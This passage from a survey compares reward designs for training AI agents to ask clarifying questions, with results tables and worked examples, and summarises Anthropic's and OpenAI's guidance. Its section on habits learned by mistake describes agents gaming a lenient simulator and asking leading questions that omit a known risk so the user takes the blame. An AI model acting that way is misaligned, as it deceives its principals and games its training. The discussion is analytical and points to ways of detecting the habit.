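The gains are only about two tasks in each domain, but the drop in the third row is larger. That clarifier was trained on a language model's ratings of question quality, and it made the agent much worse at airline tasks. Rating questions without looking at what the replies reveal seems to work poorly, which fits the weak results Zhang and colleagues got from a single-reply reward model. In a wider test with five agents, the information-gain clarifier raised success by 3.7% on average and added 0.3 steps.

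Deng and colleagues also tried leaving the earlier probability out of the reward instead of subtracting it, and average success fell from 17.8% to 12.8%. This is puzzling because their training compares several questions in the same context, and that probability is the same for all of them, so it should cancel out. The drop may come from how that version scored not asking, or from chance differences between training runs.

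Like other measures of information gain, this reward can favour a question whose answer would not change the decision. For example, it can favour asking where to send the invoice for the lunch, because the invoice is part of the manager's full goal.

### CIGAsk's comparison with the reply removed

CIGAsk, the system that Li and colleagues built, measures information about the correct answer instead of the goal. It compares the conversation as it happened with a copy from which the user's reply has been deleted:

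IG = log P(y | conversation with the reply) − log P(y | conversation without it)

Here y is the correct answer, and P comes from a copy of the model that training leaves unchanged, which keeps the reward for a given exchange fixed. Deng and colleagues instead use the clarifier's own probabilities, so their reward for the same exchange can change as the clarifier learns.

Suppose a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table lists figures for 2018 and 2019. If the frozen model gives the right figure a probability of 30% without the user's reply to the agent's question and 90% with it, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. CIGAsk limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2, multiplies it by 0.3, then rescales it against the other questions tried on the same request. After the rescaling, the 0.3 has almost no effect, and the information part raises a question's score only if the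 reply helped more than average.

Measuring information can improve the questions an agent asks, but gives it no reason to start asking. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus that depends on whether annotators marked the request as ambiguous:

| | Agent asks | Agent doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

Asking raises the bonus by 0.6 when the request is ambiguous and lowers it by 0.3 when the request is clear. Based on the bonus alone, the agent should ask whenever the chance of ambiguity is above one third. This threshold comes from the weights, as does the 25% in HiL-Bench's reward. A third component of the reward scores the final answer.

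Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with GPT-4o as the simulated user and let them ask it up to three questions per request. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on 1,952 questions about financial tables.

| Method | Answer score (0 to 1) | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks first | 0.18 | 100% | 100% |
| ReAct prompt | 0.48 | 33% | 41% |
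| Fine-tuned on sample conversations | 0.58 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.80 | 87% | 26% |

Removing the bonus made the model ask about ambiguous requests much less often, and removing the information reward made its answers after asking worse. So the two parts seem to teach different things.

Only 16% of requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so about three in five of the requests CIGAsk asks about would be clear, even though it asks about only 26% of clear requests. In 1,000 requests, it would ask about roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. The ReAct prompt would do far worse, with clear requests making up 87% of those it asks about.

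### CLEAT's comparison of two continuations

A reply can make the right answer more likely in a frozen model and still be useless to the agent, because the agent may ignore it or may have succeeded without it. CLEAT, the method of Huang and colleagues, tests this directly. From the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal, the agent continues several times with and without an extra question. The value of question z at point h is

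g(h, z) = average result after asking z − average result of carrying on

There are usually five continuations. In two, the agent carries on and may still ask its own questions. In two more, the system asks the question it currently expects to be most useful, adds the simulated user's reply and lets the agent continue. In the fifth, it tries a different question, so that training isn't limited to the questions it already rates highest. A small extra network, the controller, learns to predict g, and the agent learns from the results of all five continuations. In use, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted g if that prediction is above 0, and otherwise lets the agent keep working.

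In the delivery round with the locked gate, if the agent succeeds in one of two attempts without asking about the gate and in both attempts after asking, the estimated value of asking is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This estimate is very rough, because even if the question were worthless and the agent succeeded half the time either way, estimates from two attempts with the question and two without would have a standard deviation of 0.5. The controller has to average out this noise over many conversations.

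Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, with a larger Qwen model simulating the user. CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten of their test settings. The scores for six of them are below, as percentages.

| Setting | Untrained | Best competing method | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 26.7 | 50.5 | 63.7 |
| Deciding whether to ask (IN3) | 65.7 | 77.5 | 84.0 |
| Airline service | 23.8 | 33.3 | 35.0 |
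| Shop service | 20.9 | 30.0 | 32.5 |
| Telecom service | 20.0 | 24.2 | 24.9 |
| Questions with a missing condition | 38.7 | 46.3 | 48.4 |

The advantage is large in travel planning and on IN3, a set of requests, some complete and some not. In the last four rows, it is about as small as the variation between training runs. The trained agent recovered everything that was missing in only 35% of the questions with a missing condition, compared with 27% for the best competing method.

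A question's value changes during training, and it can fall as the agent improves. Suppose the agent succeeds 30% of the time without asking about the gate and 60% with the answer, so the question is worth 0.3. Later it learns to check the drivers' logs for gaps in arrival times, and succeeds 70% of the time without asking and 80% with the answer. The question is now worth only 0.1. If interrupting the dispatcher is as bad as a 0.2 drop in the success rate, the agent should no longer ask, although it should have earlier in training.

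In an example from Huang and colleagues, a user wants a script that averages a column of a file but doesn't say which column. The untrained model wrote a script that always used the first column, while the trained model's script let the user choose, which leaves less reason to ask. Training can also make questions more valuable. One traveller wanted "the same airline logo on every plane", meaning they preferred to fly with a single airline. The untrained model copied the phrase into a search, which failed, while the trained model found a suitable itinerary.

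To test whether updating the controller during training matters, the researchers updated it only at the end. Scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six settings.

The rewards differ most on questions that the agent doesn't need to ask. Suppose the agent could find the number of vans in a dispatcher's records within a minute. Asking for that number could still earn information gain from Deng and colleagues' reward, because the answer makes the goal easier to predict, and from CIGAsk's, because the frozen copy of the model hasn't read the records yet. HiL-Bench's reward would penalise the question, but only because a person had left that fact off the list. CLEAT doesn't need such a list and would value the question at about 0, because the agent does equally well without asking. However, CLEAT does need a simulator that can restart the same conversation several times, which a real dispatcher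 can't do.

### Habits that training can teach by mistake

All these methods use a simulated user or a fixed question tool in training, so a model can learn questions that suit the simulator. Deng and colleagues found that a helpful simulator reveals the goal even when the question is vague, so the model can earn rewards without learning to ask well. They trained with a strict simulator instead, which discloses a fact only if the question is specific and relevant. Zhang and colleagues used different simulators in training and testing, so that the model couldn't do well in testing just by adapting to the first.

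An agent trained with a strict simulator might learn to ask only for named parameters, because it gets no credit for showing the dispatcher a draft timetable, even though the draft could have revealed the locked gate.

An agent may also learn to ask so that somebody else takes the blame. For example, it could ask "Are you happy with the faster round?" without mentioning the gate. If the dispatcher says yes and the van gets stuck, the agent can point out that the dispatcher approved the plan. Raters would encourage such questions if they judged an agent less harshly for having checked first. CIGAsk's bonus could also encourage them, because it rewards any question about an ambiguous request, however little the reply contributes. CLEAT would give the question no value unless the dispatcher's reply improved the result. Evaluators could look for this habit by comparing what the agent does after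 different replies and checking whether a "yes" with no new facts is always enough for it to go ahead.

The penalty for an interruption is harder to get right, because most of these methods fix it before training. HiL-Bench's reward subtracts 0.1 for a useless question and nothing for a useful one, although both interrupt the principal. Zhang and colleagues count the interruption only to break ties, so even if 99 of 100 managers mean the sales team, their rule still ranks asking all 100 above assuming they mean that team. Wu and colleagues cap the penalty for length at 1, so questions after that point add nothing to it. Huang and colleagues penalize questions only if the benchmark does.

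A model trained with one fixed penalty for asking may ask too much of a busy executive and too little of a supervisor who is waiting to help. One remedy is to make the penalty adjustable. Li and colleagues compare CIGAsk with SGP, a 2025 method with a coefficient that controls how much the model asks. CLEAT's controller could work similarly, since it predicts a gain in the task's own units. An operator could have it ask only when the predicted gain exceeds, say, 0.2 instead of 0. A threshold above 0 would probably be wise even for a patient principal, because the controller picks the best of up to six candidates, and the highest of six rough estimates tends to be too high. Raising the threshold wouldn't limit the questions the agent asks on its own, though, because it learned to ask those without a penalty.

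### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants Claude to behave. It wants the model to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but to read requests neither too literally nor too freely. Anthropic acknowledges that waiting for a person during long autonomous tasks can waste a lot of time, and wants Claude to look for ways to avoid this, such as posing the question and working on something else meanwhile, or making choices that are clear and reversible. It considers a pause most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

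Under the first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, the assistant should ask instead of guessing if a request is noticeably unclear and the user is there in real time, but by default it should not ask if a program will use the output. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI leaned towards having the assistant give a robust answer or a safe guess, stating assumptions and asking questions where appropriate. It called for more caution from agents when the user's goals are unclear, to keep the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding low.

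The two companies largely agree about agents. Both give more weight to whether a mistake can be undone than to how uncertain the agent is, which is close to deciding by the value of information. They differ more over ordinary conversation, where the model should generally answer and state its assumptions under OpenAI's 2025 text, but ask if the ambiguity is genuine under Anthropic's. Neither company gives numbers, so the people who train the models still have to decide what counts as genuine ambiguity or an appropriate question.

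The published rewards don't yet reflect the companies' shared concern with irreversible mistakes. In HiL-Bench's reward, a gap that determines which customer records the agent deletes counts the same as one that determines the wording of a warning. CIGAsk scores the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. CLEAT could account for irreversible harm without changing its method, because it learns from whatever task result it receives, but somebody would have to build training tasks that penalize deleting the wrong records far more than choosing the wrong words.
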